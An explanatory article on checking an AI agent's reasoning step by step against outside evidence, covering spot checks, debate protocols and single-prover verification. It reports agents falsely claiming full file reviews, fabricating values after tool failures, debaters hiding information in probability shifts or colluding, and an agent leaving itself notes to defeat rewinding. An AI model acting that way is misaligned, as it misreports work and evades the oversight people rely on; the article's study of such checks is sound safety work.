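# Checking an AI agent's reasoning step by step against outside evidence

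## What it means to check a step against an outside source

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model and tools to carry out tasks, such as searching a database, running code or sending a payment. An agent usually gives reasons for its answers and actions. A person or another program can check those reasons one at a time against a source that the agent does not control, such as a system log, the result of running a program, a written rule or a person's judgement.

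Suppose a shop uses an agent to handle refunds. A customer asks for a refund on a kettle, and the agent approves it and gives four reasons: she passed the identity check, she bought the kettle less than 30 days ago, the kettle is undamaged, and shop policy therefore allows a refund. Each reason can be checked against an obvious source.

| Step | Where to look | What is there | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
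| 1. The customer passed the identity check | Login log | An entry showing a correct one-time code | Supported |
| 2. She bought the kettle less than 30 days ago | Order database | A purchase date 19 days back | Supported |
| 3. The kettle is undamaged | Human inspector at the returns desk | Nothing: nobody inspected the kettle, and it has since gone to recycling | Undetermined |
| 4. Policy therefore allows a refund | Rule book | A rule granting refunds to identified customers for undamaged goods within 30 days | Supported, if steps 1 to 3 hold |

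Row three is awkward because the result depends on how somebody phrased the query. The record is empty, so a program that searches for a damage report will find none and pass the step, while a program that searches for a clean inspection will find none and fail it.

Checking all four steps takes more work than trusting the agent's report, but those reports are often unreliable. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, gave twelve models review jobs over sets of files that fit within each model's context window, then compared the final reports with the recorded tool calls. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent had not looked at every file, even though a single distinctive line from a file was enough to count as looking. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, the agent either claimed a full review or did not mention the gap. Agents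 that falsely claimed a full review also missed planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that read every file. The 67.9% figure comes directly from the transcripts, but the 80.4% figure is subject to some classification error because a language model sorted the reports into categories.

### The terms

A *justification* is the list of steps an agent gives to support an answer or action. A *step* is one claim in that list, together with the earlier claims it is supposed to follow from, so step 4 of the refund case includes its dependence on the first three. The *verifier* is the person or program that decides whether to accept the justification, and the *prover* is the untrusted model that supplies it.

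An *oracle* is an outside source that the verifier can query about a step without seeing how the source works. The word comes from the theory of computation and doesn't imply that the source is wise. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) defines an oracle as a function that takes a string of bits and returns a single bit, and gives human judgement, search results, sensor readings and the outputs of other software as examples. The login log and the returns inspector are oracles in this sense.

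The verifier judges whether the evidence supports a step, refutes it or leaves it *undetermined*. It also accepts the justification as a whole, rejects it, or declines to do either, which is called *abstention*.

A checking procedure is *complete* if the verifier accepts a correct justification with high probability, and *sound* if the verifier rejects a false claim with high probability, whatever the prover does. Either property is trivial to achieve alone, since a verifier can be perfectly complete by accepting everything or perfectly sound by rejecting everything. Brown-Cohen and colleagues define both properties numerically in a setting with two competing provers. The verifier must accept a true claim with probability at least c and a false one with probability at most s, where c is above one half and s is below it. Any fixed gap between c and s is enough, because repeating the procedure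 and taking the majority outcome pushes c towards 1 and s towards 0.

An oracle that always returns one bit cannot return "no record", so the third verdict has no counterpart in this formal description. The verdict is also missing from the review protocol in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026). Every review there ends in acceptance or rejection, and the verifier rejects by default when the allotted rounds run out. Rejecting by default protects soundness, but in the refund case it would also mean turning a customer away because the shop kept poor records.

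### Three questions about one step

Checking a step can mean asking whether its premise is true, whether it follows from what came before, or whether the stated reason actually drove the agent. People use words like "faithful" or "correct" for all three, but a check that settles one may not settle the others.

In *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces*, Lee and Hockenmaier (2025) distinguish the first two as groundedness and validity. Suppose a model writes that Albert Einstein died in 1965. If the material supplied with the question gives 1955, the step is ungrounded. If the model has already written that Einstein was born in 1879 and died at 76, the step is invalid, and the verifier can detect this from the text alone. Groundedness means agreement with the supplied material, which is a little weaker than truth, because a step that repeats a wrong date from the shop's order database would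 still be grounded.

The refund case can fail on the second question alone. If the policy excludes goods bought on sale and the kettle was on sale, step 4 would not follow even if steps 1 to 3 were all true.

A right answer does not show that the steps behind it were sound. Lee and Hockenmaier cite ProcessBench, a collection of model solutions to mathematics problems, where the share of invalid reasoning with a correct final answer reaches 51.8% on olympiad-level problems. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) recommends testing validity mechanically wherever possible, such as by redoing the arithmetic or replaying an agent's tool calls, and warns against judging it by how plausible the text looks.

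When an agent acts, its action may also differ from its stated decision. Wang (2026), in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, had models play Texas Hold'em in a simulator with a reference action for every decision. The models almost always did what they said they would, with mismatch rates of 0.7% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 1.4% for DeepSeek-Reasoner. The failures came earlier, when the stated decision did not follow from the model's reasoning, sometimes because the model misapplied a rule it had just stated. These low mismatch rates depend on reading the decision from an explicit tag. When Wang extracted it from free text, the apparent mismatch rose to 22–26%, mostly as an artefact of the parsing.

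The third question is different. The refund agent may have paid because the customer threatened a bad review, and only wrote its four reasons afterwards. Even if all four reasons were true and every inference held, no log of logins or purchases would show why the agent paid.

To test this, researchers have to intervene inside the model. In *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026) had small models look up a chain of two to six facts about made-up names and write down each intermediate name. For each step, they ran a second version of the problem in which one altered fact led to a different name. They copied the network's internal activations from the words where the model stated that name and pasted them into the original run at the matching place. If the final answer then switched to exactly the one the altered name implied, the written step was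 causally affecting the answer.

This happened for 76.9% of steps in Qwen3-4B, compared with 11.3% when the same activations were put into a random position. In the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, it happened for 54.8% of steps, falling from 68.4% on two-fact chains to 29.7% on six-fact chains. A more common test edits the written step and lets the model continue from there. That test gave 88.2% on Qwen3-4B, making the reasoning look more causal than the activation test did. These are tiny models on an artificial task, so the percentages can't be assumed to hold for a commercial agent. The gap between the two tests seems more useful, since most outsiders can edit text but few can access a model's activations.

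A verifier often doesn't need to answer the third question. Zhang and colleagues use the term "verifiability without transparency" for cases where a user can decide whether to accept a claim by checking its content, without learning how the model arrived at it. If the kettle is undamaged and the policy applies, the refund is right, whatever the agent's reason for paying it. The real reason matters more for the next customer, because an agent that pays when threatened will do so again when the kettle is cracked and the refund is wrong.

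### How many steps to check

A four-step justification is short enough to check in full, but a long one may not be, especially when the oracle is a human expert who charges by the hour. In that case, the verifier can make *spot checks*, which are queries to the oracle about randomly chosen steps.

Suppose a fraction f of the steps is false. The verifier draws a step at random, checks it, puts it back and draws again, k times in all. One draw misses the false steps with probability 1 − f. Because the draws are independent, all k of them miss with probability

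(1 − f)^k.

For a 95% chance of hitting at least one false step, this has to be 0.05 or less, so k must be at least ln 0.05 / ln(1 − f). If one step in 100 is false, that comes to 299 checks. If ten in 100 are false, 29 are enough. (For small f, 3/f is a good approximation.)

The formula does not depend on the length of the justification. The same 299 checks suffice for a million steps of which 10,000 are false, which makes spot checks attractive for long justifications.

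Random drawing has little or no advantage over reading every step when only one step is false. In a justification of 100 steps, 299 random draws are about three times as many checks as reading every step once, which would be certain to catch the error. Drawing without putting steps back reduces the number to 95, five fewer than reading every step.

Zhang and colleagues apply the same arithmetic to a model's claim that a conference schedule has no conflicts. The claim breaks into J separate requirements. If at least one fails, checking one at random will miss the problem with probability at most 1 − 1/J, which is the formula above with f = 1/J and k = 1. The organiser must list the requirements before the conversation starts and compare the schedule with fixed records, because otherwise the model could steer the checks away from the conflict. The formula also assumes that a false step fails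 whenever the verifier draws it, which an unreliable oracle does not guarantee.

How much one false step matters depends on the structure of the argument. In a chain, the conclusion depends on every step, so one false step is enough to make the argument fail. If the kettle has a crack, the agent may still be right about the identity check and the purchase date, but the policy no longer allows the refund. The risk of a mistake also grows with the length of the chain. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time, independently, gets through 100 steps without a mistake only about 37% of the time. Brown-Cohen and colleagues mention laws and contracts in which a misplaced comma cost governments and companies millions of dollars.

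If an output depends on every one of many oracle answers being right, the verifier has to check them all and saves no work, whatever the protocol. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, give this as the intuition behind an impossibility result by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan. Spot checks are useful when the output would still hold despite a few wrong answers, a property called robust computation.

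### Wrong answers and empty records

A *noisy oracle* sometimes gives wrong answers, or different answers when the verifier repeats a question. *Missing evidence* means that the oracle has nothing that settles the step, because nobody recorded it or because somebody lost, hid or withheld the record.

Misjudgment and missing evidence need different remedies. If each inspector misjudges one kettle in ten, and their errors are independent, the majority of three inspectors is wrong less than 3% of the time. Real inspectors share training and blind spots, so the gain is probably smaller. Adding inspectors doesn't help when the kettle has been recycled, because none of them can examine it.

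Sometimes the evidence exists, but the verifier hasn't been given it. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes language models that grade an agent's work from a fixed packet of text, when the decisive fact is in a file, a database or the result of running the code. A verifier that can open the file or run the code will find it. The refund case is worse because the inspection never took place, so there is no evidence of it to find.

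An agent may also conceal missing evidence before a verifier checks its reasoning. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) reports that when a tool fails, agents assert a value they do not have, or invent a reason for withholding one, in 10–25% of cases, depending on the prompt. Their behavior depended almost entirely on whether the tool's response flagged the failure. Agents that received an explicit failure signal reported it honestly. So if the shop's inspection system returns a blank field instead of an error, one should expect claims like "the kettle is undamaged."

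### Where the idea comes from

The idea of a prover and a verifier dates from the 1980s. *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof-Systems* (Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff, 1985) contrasts proofs that can be written down in a book with proofs that can be explained in class, where the listener can interrupt with questions. In the paper's model, the listener is a fast but limited verifier that flips coins, and the prover has unlimited computing power. The verifier needs to trust only the randomness of its own coins, not the prover.

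In one of their examples, the prover claims that a number x is not a perfect square in arithmetic modulo m. The verifier picks a random number, squares it, and flips a coin. It sends the square on heads and the square times x on tails. The prover must then say how the coin landed. If x is a non-square, the two kinds of message differ and a powerful prover can always tell. If x is a square, they look identical and the prover can only guess, so it passes n rounds with probability 1/2^n. When the prover answers correctly over many rounds, the verifier can be confident that x is a non-square, which it could not have worked out alone.

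*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) applied the scheme to supervising AI, with a human judge as the verifier and two models arguing against each other. The second model has a technical purpose as well as an intuitive one. The strongest classical theorems about a single prover cover tasks with an exact mathematical definition. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that these theorems become false once the computation can consult a black box, such as human judgement.

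## Two debating models and a few human judgements

A second model can search a long justification for a single false step, which random spot checks are unlikely to find. In doubly-efficient debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed in 2023, debater A defends the result of a long computation and debater B disputes it. The verifier then queries the oracle only about the step where the debaters disagree.

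A computation here can be any set of written instructions, including ones that call for human judgement. One of the paper's examples is a review of the research on whether caffeine helps college students learn. The instructions are to find the studies, discard any with clear methodological flaws and run the statistics on the rest. A person has to judge whether a flaw is "clear", and a large review might require hundreds of these judgements.

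"Doubly efficient" means the verifier does little work and the honest debater does a manageable amount. In the original 2018 debate proposal, the honest debater might have had to simulate an exponential number of steps, but here a polynomial number is enough, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power.

### Halving the disagreement

Suppose the shop's agent has worked through 1,024 refund requests, and A claims the correct total is $41,200, which B disputes. A states the running total after request 512. If the final total is wrong, either this midpoint total is already wrong or a mistake comes after it. B picks the half that contains the mistake, A states the running total in the middle of that half, and they continue. After ten rounds one request remains, perhaps the one for the kettle, and the verifier asks the inspector a single question.

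The general protocol replaces the running total with a complete snapshot of the computation's memory. A computation of T steps takes about log₂ T rounds, so a million steps need about 20. An honest A always wins by giving the true snapshots. If A's claim is false, an honest B always wins, because it can run the computation itself and see which half is wrong. The verifier needs at most one oracle query.

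A simpler version uses cross-examination, in which separate copies of a debater are questioned and cannot communicate with each other. With a language model, clearing the earlier messages is enough to create a separate copy. A writes out the whole computation, B names one position in it, and the verifier reads that step and the earlier entries it depends on. The same protocol works if A also had to devise the plan. A then adds an argument that the plan is sound, and B can attack any step of that argument too.

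The verifier reads very little of the debate. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) shows that reading log s + 3 bits is enough for any problem that a circuit of size s can solve. For a circuit with a million logic gates, that is about 23 bits. Questions put to people are counted separately.

### When the oracle answers randomly

People disagree about whether a study has a clear flaw, so the same question can get different answers. A transcript of yes-or-no answers then has no single correct version for A to write down. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore have A commit to probabilities, one bit of the transcript at a time:

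1. A states the probability that the next bit is 1, given the earlier bits it depends on.
2. A and B each supply a random number between 0 and 1. The protocol adds the two and drops any whole number from the sum.
3. If the result is no larger than A's probability, the next bit is 1. Otherwise it is 0.
4. B can stop the debate and challenge A's probability for that bit. If B does not, the debate moves on.
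5. After a challenge, the verifier samples the oracle many times on that bit alone. A loses if the observed share of 1s is too far from the stated probability, and wins otherwise. If B never challenges, the last bit of the transcript is the verdict.

The joint draw in the second step stops A from stating a fair probability and then choosing whichever bit suits it. The result is uniformly random as long as at least one debater picks its number uniformly at random and neither sees the other's number first.

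In the caffeine review, A might leave out a study and state that 75% of raters would call it clearly flawed. If B challenges this, raters judge that one study. A wins if close to 75% of them call it clearly flawed, so A doesn't have to show that leaving it out was the only reasonable choice.

A could still shift every probability by an amount too small to detect, and over a long computation these errors might add up and reverse the result. The theorem rules this out by requiring the computation to be *K-Lipschitz*, which means that changing every oracle probability by at most δ changes the probability of the final answer by at most K times δ.

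A computation that returns the answer to a single question has K = 1. One that returns "yes" only if the answers to all T questions are yes can have K as large as T, because small drops in the probability of each yes compound. A majority vote over many questions can be much less sensitive. If 90% of raters would answer yes to each question, the probabilities have to fall by about 40 percentage points before the majority changes, so K is about 2.5.

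For a K-Lipschitz computation, Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove completeness of 3/5 and soundness of 2/5. The verifier makes on the order of K² oracle queries, however many steps the computation has. A claim counts as true here if the computation would output yes more than two thirds of the time, and false if it would do so less than one third of the time.

### What a constant number of queries can hide

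The number of queries doesn't grow with the length of the computation, but it can still be huge. The protocol sets d = 150K, rounded up, and has the verifier draw

r = 192 · d² · log 100

samples after a challenge. For K = 1, d is 150 and d² is 22,500, so r is 4,320,000 times log 100. The logarithm has to be the natural one, because the proof bounds the chance of a bad estimate by 2e^(−r/(192d²)) and needs this to equal 1/50. Since ln 100 is about 4.6, the verifier needs about 19.9 million samples.

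These constants are in the original paper. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) repeats them, except that it gives the completeness as 2/3, which is more than the original proof establishes.

The number is so large because the verifier has to measure a probability very precisely. With K = 1, A loses if its stated probability is off by 1/600 or more, and the proof allows a sampling error of half that, about a twelfth of a percentage point. At ten seconds per judgement, 19.9 million judgements would take one person about 28 years of full-time work. A verifier who instead carried out the instructions, asking each question once, would be right more than two thirds of the time. So with these constants, debate needs fewer human judgements only if the computation involves more than about 20 million questions.

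One run is also not very reliable. Raising its reliability from 3/5 to 95% by majority vote takes about 65 runs, or 1.3 billion samples if B challenges an oracle answer in every run. Because r grows with K², doubling K quadruples the number of samples. The theorem therefore saves queries only when K grows more slowly than the square root of T.

The number of samples is this high partly because of the bound used in the proof. Hoeffding's inequality, another standard bound, gives the same precision with about 3.3 million. The paper also reports a computer-checked version of the theorem with different constants, which its authors advise readers to trust over the printed ones. The verifier does no work if B never challenges, and needs no human judgements if the disputed step is mechanical. Still, I would not read "a constant number of queries" as "a few" unless the oracle always gives the same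 answer, in which case the number is one.

Holland and colleagues show that the tolerance also lets A shift its probabilities by amounts too small to affect the outcome and use the pattern of shifts to pass on information about an unrelated matter. The amount of information can grow in proportion to the number of rounds, even though A wins honestly on the question under debate. To limit this, they propose testing for discrepancies that persist over a window of rounds, which reduces how much information A can pass on but doesn't eliminate it.

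### What the guarantee assumes

The theorem assumes that one debater is honest, whatever the other does. If both are dishonest, B can leave A's false step unchallenged, and then the verifier never checks it. Training is meant to prevent this by making the debate zero-sum, so that B gains whenever it exposes an error. Human raters settle the challenges during training, but nobody does once the model is in use. Users then trust A's output unless B objects.

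Both debaters must also be able to carry out the computation and predict the oracle. For K = 1, an honest debater must predict, to within 1/1200, the share of raters who would say yes to each question that comes up. Brown-Cohen and colleagues concede that this may assume more ability than the models have, and leave open whether a rougher prediction would be enough.

The oracle has to be able to answer the disputed question. If the dispute depends on whether the kettle had a crack, but the kettle has gone to recycling and can't be inspected, the formal oracle still returns a bit and one debater still wins. The protocol also uses the raters' answers as its standard, so it does not correct a mistake that most of them share.

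Finally, A has to write out every step in a form a person could judge. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a post that accompanies the 2023 paper, explains why this may be impractical. A model might answer quickly using a rule of thumb learned from its training data, while a justification people could check might be as long as the training data.

### Obfuscated arguments

Debaters could avoid writing everything out by expanding only the part in dispute. If a model's reasoning has 1,000 steps, and each one expands into 1,000 steps that a person could check, the full version has a million steps. Expanding only the step that B attacks means writing about 2,000 steps.

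*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) illustrates this with a dispute over code. A submits a large change to a program, and B claims that one function returns the wrong value for a certain input. A defends the function by tracing its execution. B then disputes one line of the trace, a call to a library, and A cites the library's documentation. B replies that the production system runs a different version of the library from the one documented. The judge can settle the dispute by looking up the version number, without understanding the rest of the code.

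This works because B knows where the error is. In an *obfuscated argument*, a flaw exists but neither side can locate it. The standard example uses a number x that is the product of two large secret primes. Both debaters can run a quick test showing that x is not prime. A nevertheless claims that x is prime, divides the possible factors into intervals, and claims for each interval that it contains no factor. At most two of these interval claims are false. To find one, B would have to factor x, which nobody knows how to do efficiently for such numbers.

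B can therefore determine that A's argument is wrong, but can win only by a lucky guess. Brown-Cohen and colleagues report that obfuscation also emerged naturally outside number theory, in earlier debate experiments that Beth Barnes described in 2020.

One proposed remedy was for B to give A a similar problem whose answer B already knows. B could multiply two primes of its own and ask a fresh copy of A which interval contains a factor. If A claims to know and gets it wrong, B has caught it. But a commenter on the post pointed out that A can answer "I don't know" without admitting anything about the original number. The reply was that nobody yet knew how to formalise the similarity between the two problems well enough to make the protocol work.

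### Prover-estimator debate

In the 2025 protocol, A, the prover, breaks a claim into subclaims. B, the estimator, assigns each one a probability of being true and no longer has to find the flaw. A then has to show that B's probabilities are wrong, by choosing a subclaim and saying whether B's figure is too high or too low. The debate continues on that subclaim, and in the last round the verifier compares B's probability with human judgement.

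A also earns a reward during the debate if B's probabilities for the subclaims are inconsistent with the probability B gave for the claim above them and A predicted the direction of the error. The rewards grow from round to round, so an honest A can recover its earlier losses when B finally contradicts itself or the human judge.

Suppose A splits the false claim about x into 100 subclaims, one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. B gives each a 1% chance of being false. The one A picks will probably be true, so B is off by only one percentage point and A earns almost nothing. B can still be confident that the overall claim is false, because B states each probability conditional on the answers to the earlier subclaims. For example, if the first 99 are true, the last one must be false.

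But B can also defeat a correct argument by casting slight doubt on every part of it. The theorem rules this out by requiring the argument to be stable. An argument is *(ε, ρ)-stable* if changing the probability of every subclaim by less than ε changes the probability of the conclusion by less than ρε. The main theorem uses ρ = 1/2, so with ε = 0.1, changing the subclaims by less than ten percentage points must change the conclusion by less than five.

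The refund justification fails this test. If all four steps are certain, the conclusion is certain too, but if each is only 90% likely, the probability of the conclusion drops to 0.9⁴, or about 66%. Any argument that needs all its steps has this problem. A claim that rests on the majority of many independent reports would pass, because the majority is still almost certainly right when each report is 90% reliable.

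Stability protects honest provers, who may lose with a correct argument without it. Even without stability, an honest estimator can still win on average against false arguments. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest making fragile arguments stable by collecting several independent pieces of evidence for each human judgement and taking the majority. Soundness then also depends on the evidence being independent, which the protocol cannot check. For example, three inspectors who all rely on the same blurry photograph of the kettle would look like three pieces of evidence.

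The guarantee also holds only on average over many questions, so the result on any particular one may be wrong. The bound on B's computation can be enormous, because it grows with 2^(2q), where q is the number of subclaims at each level. In the theorem, q is a constant of order c·(8/ε)^c, where n^c is roughly the length of the full argument for a question of length n. With c = 2 and ε just under 1/2, the loosest value allowed, q is about 512 if the unspecified constant factor is 1, and 2^(2q) then has 309 digits. A trained network might need far less computation than this upper bound, but only an experiment could show that.

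### A test with reinforcement learning

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained language models to play the prover and estimator roles. They used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about passages often several thousand words long. Each debate began with the claim that a particular answer was correct. Two commercial language models, gpt-5-mini and Gemini Flash 2.0, stood in for the human oracle, using a majority vote over repeated checks to reach a judgement.

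Both debaters started as copies of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a very small model. Training ran for up to 100 iterations, with three debates per question. The estimator learned every iteration from the oracle's verdicts on the subclaims. The prover was trained with reinforcement learning every fifth iteration, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

Neither debater learned much. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 0.6 with no upward trend. The prover's average reward was mostly negative, and it behaved much like the original model. Versions with 3 and 8 billion parameters did no better. Their rewards were near zero, and their estimates still fluctuated heavily. The 8-billion-parameter run took four days for 120 iterations.

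A sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter model suggests why. The prover's subclaims had little to do with the claims they were supposed to support, and the estimator gave probabilities near 0.5 at every level, even though it was given the passage. Guan and Hou argue that these failures reinforce each other. Incoherent subclaims make the oracle's verdicts noisy, noisy verdicts make the estimator hard to train, and a badly calibrated estimator gives the prover no useful signal. They call this a mismatch between the incentives in the theory and what gradient-based training can learn.

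They also describe the failure as structural rather than a matter of scale, but their evidence doesn't establish this. They list small models, shallow debates and limited computing power among their limitations. A prover that learns at every fifth iteration gets only about 20 updates in a run of 100, so it unsurprisingly hardly changed. They did not test obfuscated arguments, and they report neither final-answer accuracy nor results for the ordinary debate they planned as a comparison. The experiment does show that rewarding the right behavior is not enough when the models can't yet write a coherent subclaim or estimate its probability.

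### Letting B object to fragile arguments

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) replaces the estimator's probabilities with a simpler choice. After A breaks a claim into subclaims, B either disputes one of them or objects that the argument is too sensitive to small errors. If the objection is correct, A loses.

Suppose a claim holds if most of 99 published papers support it, and A says that 66 do. If the claim is false, at most 49 papers support it, so A is wrong about at least 17 of the 66. Even without knowing where the errors are, B has about a one in four chance of finding one by checking one of the 66 papers at random. If A says that only 50 papers support the claim, a single error could overturn the majority, and B might have to check all 50 to find it. In that case B can object instead.

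A quantity called fractional block sensitivity extends this reasoning to other ways of combining subclaims. It is about 4 for the 66 papers, which matches B's one in four chance. In a debate three levels deep with the same sensitivity at each level, B reaches a false statement with probability at least 1/64. The full tree has 99³, or 970,299, statements at the bottom. For a chain in which every step is necessary, the sensitivity equals the number of steps, and B does no better than picking a step at random.

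This protocol handles the same class of problems as prover-estimator debate, but its guarantee holds for each question separately. Honesty is also each debater's best strategy whatever the other does. In the earlier protocol, B's winning strategy depends on A's, so training has to keep adapting B to a changing opponent. Li and colleagues therefore expect the new protocol to be easier to train. The new protocol would probably not have made Guan and Hou's experiment succeed, since A still has to write subclaims that are relevant to the claim above them.

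Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better on these problems while it treats human judgement as a black box. Checking sensitive arguments therefore takes many human judgements, whatever strategy the debaters use. Chen and colleagues do without the second model in two cases. One is robust computation, a special case of limited sensitivity in which every oracle answer carries equal weight. The other requires instead that the oracle's answers have a simple algebraic structure.

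## One untrusted model and random spot checks

Debate gives no guarantee when both models are dishonest. An alternative is to question a single untrusted model and check a few of its steps with the oracle, but no efficient protocol of this kind works for every computation. Barbara, Chiesa and Guan (2025) proved this in *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM do not Exist*, using a random function as the oracle. The result holds even if the verifier can ask follow-up questions and the model has limited computing power.

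*Incrementally Verifiable Oracle Aided Computation* (Goldwasser and Kalai, 2026) describes how a prover can change one oracle answer and do everything else honestly. Suppose the shop's agent claims that all 10,000 customers it refunded had passed the identity check, when one had not. It can invent a login record for that customer and draw every later inference correctly. A verifier that looks up 100 random customers has a 1% chance of finding the false record. Questioning the agent about its reasoning won't help, because its inferences are correct.

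### Why a proof has to "relativize"

Classical proof systems can catch a single false step by translating the whole computation into algebra. The variables, normally 0 or 1, can then take many other values, and one wrong bit changes the result at almost all of them. The verifier picks some of these values at random and checks the result there.

Anyone can work out an ordinary program's correct values at the extra points from its instructions. This doesn't work for a person. An inspector can say whether a kettle is cracked (1) or not (0), but has no answer for a kettle with the value 17.

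A protocol *relativizes* if its guarantees still hold when the computation, the prover and the verifier can all consult an arbitrary oracle. Chen and colleagues quote the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team as saying that "in order to be relevant to AI safety, an interactive proof result must relativize". The team reasons that human verifiers behave like oracles.

Debate relativizes. To get the same property with a single prover, Chen and colleagues restrict either the computation or the oracle.

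### Robust computations

A computation is *ε-robust* if its output stays the same when up to a fraction ε of the oracle's answers change. So if the prover claims a false output, more than a fraction ε of the answers in any list that leads to it must be false, and random checks will soon find one of them.

Suppose the agent claims that most of a million returned kettles arrived damaged, when inspectors would find damage in only 490,000. To reach a majority, it has to misreport at least 10,001 kettles, slightly more than 1%, so ε is 0.01. Chen and colleagues use 2/ε checks, which comes to 200 here. All of them miss with probability at most

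(1 − ε)^(2/ε) ≤ 1/e²,

or about 13.5%. With 1,375 checks, the probability falls to one in a million.

The verifier could also ignore the agent and estimate the majority by inspecting random kettles, but it would need about 3,000 inspections to be wrong no more than 13.5% of the time. With the agent's list, the verifier only has to find one false entry, whereas with polling it has to distinguish 49% from just over 50%. Checking a list takes on the order of 1/ε queries and polling takes on the order of 1/ε², so the list is most useful when the result is close.

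### Fixing the list before the checks

Spot checks fail if the prover can change its list after learning which entries the verifier will read. The verifier also needs to know that the output follows from the list, without repeating the computation. The simplest protocol for robust computations has four steps:

1. The prover runs the computation, records every oracle question and answer, and sends the verifier a short fingerprint of the record. The fingerprint comes from a hash tree, which lets the prover reveal single entries later and lets the verifier check that they belonged to the original record.
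2. The prover shows that it knows a record that matches the fingerprint and leads to the claimed output. A protocol that Joe Kilian published in 1992 does this with very little communication. It works here because the recorded answers take the place of the oracle.
3. The verifier picks 2/ε entries at random and asks the prover to reveal them.
4. The verifier puts those questions to the oracle and accepts only if every answer matches.

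Kilian's protocol establishes that the conclusion follows from the premises, and the spot checks test whether the premises are true.

A prover that could break the hash function could still cheat. To prevent cheating even by a prover with unlimited computing power, Chen and colleagues replace the fingerprint with an interactive proof of proximity. The verifier in such a proof reads a few entries of a long record and rejects if the record is far from every valid one. The prover must also show that the questions it reveals are the ones the instructions call for.

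This becomes harder when later questions depend on earlier answers. For example, an agent might ask which supplier made a kettle and then ask about that supplier's recall notices. If the proof allows a few wrong answers at the first level, many slightly different records are possible, each with its own later questions. A dishonest prover could switch between these records depending on what the verifier asks.

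To prevent this, the prover sends a checksum for each level of questions at the start. The checksums are long enough that two different records close to the same correct one can't have the same checksums, so the prover has to stick to one record. The verifier then works backwards from the last level, checking that the questions at each level follow from the earlier answers.

The number of oracle queries depends on the setting:

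| Setting | Computing power of a cheating prover | Oracle queries | Rounds of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust, questions don't depend on earlier answers | Unlimited | σ/ε | D |
| Robust, d levels of dependent questions | Unlimited | σd/ε | dD |
| Robust, any number of levels | Limited | 1/ε | Constant |
| Not necessarily robust, low-degree oracle | Limited | 1 | Logarithmic |

Here 2^−σ is the largest allowed chance of accepting a false claim, and D is the length of the longest chain of operations in the computation. The entries leave out constants, and the entries for unlimited provers also leave out logarithmic factors. The robust protocol for limited provers only guarantees an error of at most 1/2 per run, so the verifier would have to repeat it.

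The verifier may still need to do a lot of computing. With an unlimited prover, the verifier's running time includes a term proportional to ε times the total number of oracle questions. If ε is fixed, this term grows in proportion to the computation, even though the number of queries doesn't.

### An oracle with algebraic structure

The one-query protocol needs an oracle whose answers are the values of a low-degree polynomial. The prover commits to two polynomials, G for the questions and F for the answers. G(1), G(2) and so on are the actual questions in the computation. The verifier picks a random point u from a very large set and has the prover reveal G(u) and F(u). It then queries the oracle on G(u) and compares the answer with F(u).

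Two different polynomials of degree k agree at no more than k points, so if even one recorded answer is false, F disagrees with the oracle almost everywhere. With a million questions, an oracle of degree 100 and 2^128 points to choose from, a false F passes with probability at most about 3 × 10^−31, so the computation doesn't have to be robust.

But G(u) almost never corresponds to a real question. A standard construction extends any database to these extra points, but each new value combines entries from the whole database, so someone the verifier trusts has to compute it. There is no known way to extend human judgement like this, so the verifier would still have to ask meaningless questions, such as one about a crack with the value 17.

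### Restoring the model to a saved state

The fingerprint and checksums stop the prover from adapting its answers to earlier questions. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) gets the same effect by resetting the prover after each question. A verifier that controls the machine an AI model runs on can save the model's state and restore it later. The verifier lets the model work out its record, saves the state, asks for one entry, restores the state and asks for another.

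Each answer can then depend only on the saved state and the question just asked, so the model's possible answers are fixed, as if it had written them all down in advance. Clearing a debater's messages before cross-examination works for the same reason.

The guarantee fails if the model can store anything outside the saved state. An agent that can write to a file or send a message could leave itself a note about each question. The verifier would have to disconnect the agent's tools during questioning or also restore everything those tools can change.

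The verifier must also catch errors in the mechanical steps between oracle answers. A random check would usually miss one slip among millions, so the prover encodes its record with an error-correcting code, which spreads any change to the record over a large share of the encoded version. The code doesn't help with false oracle answers, because a record with one invented login can be encoded just as consistently as a true one. The computation itself must therefore be robust, meaning that the prover can't reach a false output without many false answers.

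The verifier reads the program once in advance. After that, its work depends almost entirely on the length of the input and output and on 1/ε, and the number of oracle queries is on the order of 1/ε. The protocol uses no cryptography and works against provers with unlimited computing power. Guan and colleagues see this as an advantage partly because recent AI-generated results, still under review, would undermine some standard hardness assumptions if correct.

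They also compared rewinding with Flock, a current proof system that uses cryptographic commitments, on a hash computation with no oracle. Their prover was 1.8 to 2.1 times faster. Part of the speedup came from a lower security level, which is acceptable because a cheating prover gets only one attempt per run and can't retry in private.

### A test on handwritten digits

Guan and colleagues tested the full protocol on MNIST, a standard dataset of handwritten digit images. Their oracle was a small classifier that receives only six of an image's nonzero pixels. It classifies the digit correctly for 59.4% of random pixel selections.

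Each circuit ran the classifier on many selections from one image and output yes if the classifier assigned a given digit to more than half of them. The number of selections, and therefore of oracle gates, ranged from 2^8 (256) to 2^26 (about 67 million). The researchers used the first 50 test images for which the smallest circuit accepted the right digit and had an ε of at least 1/8.

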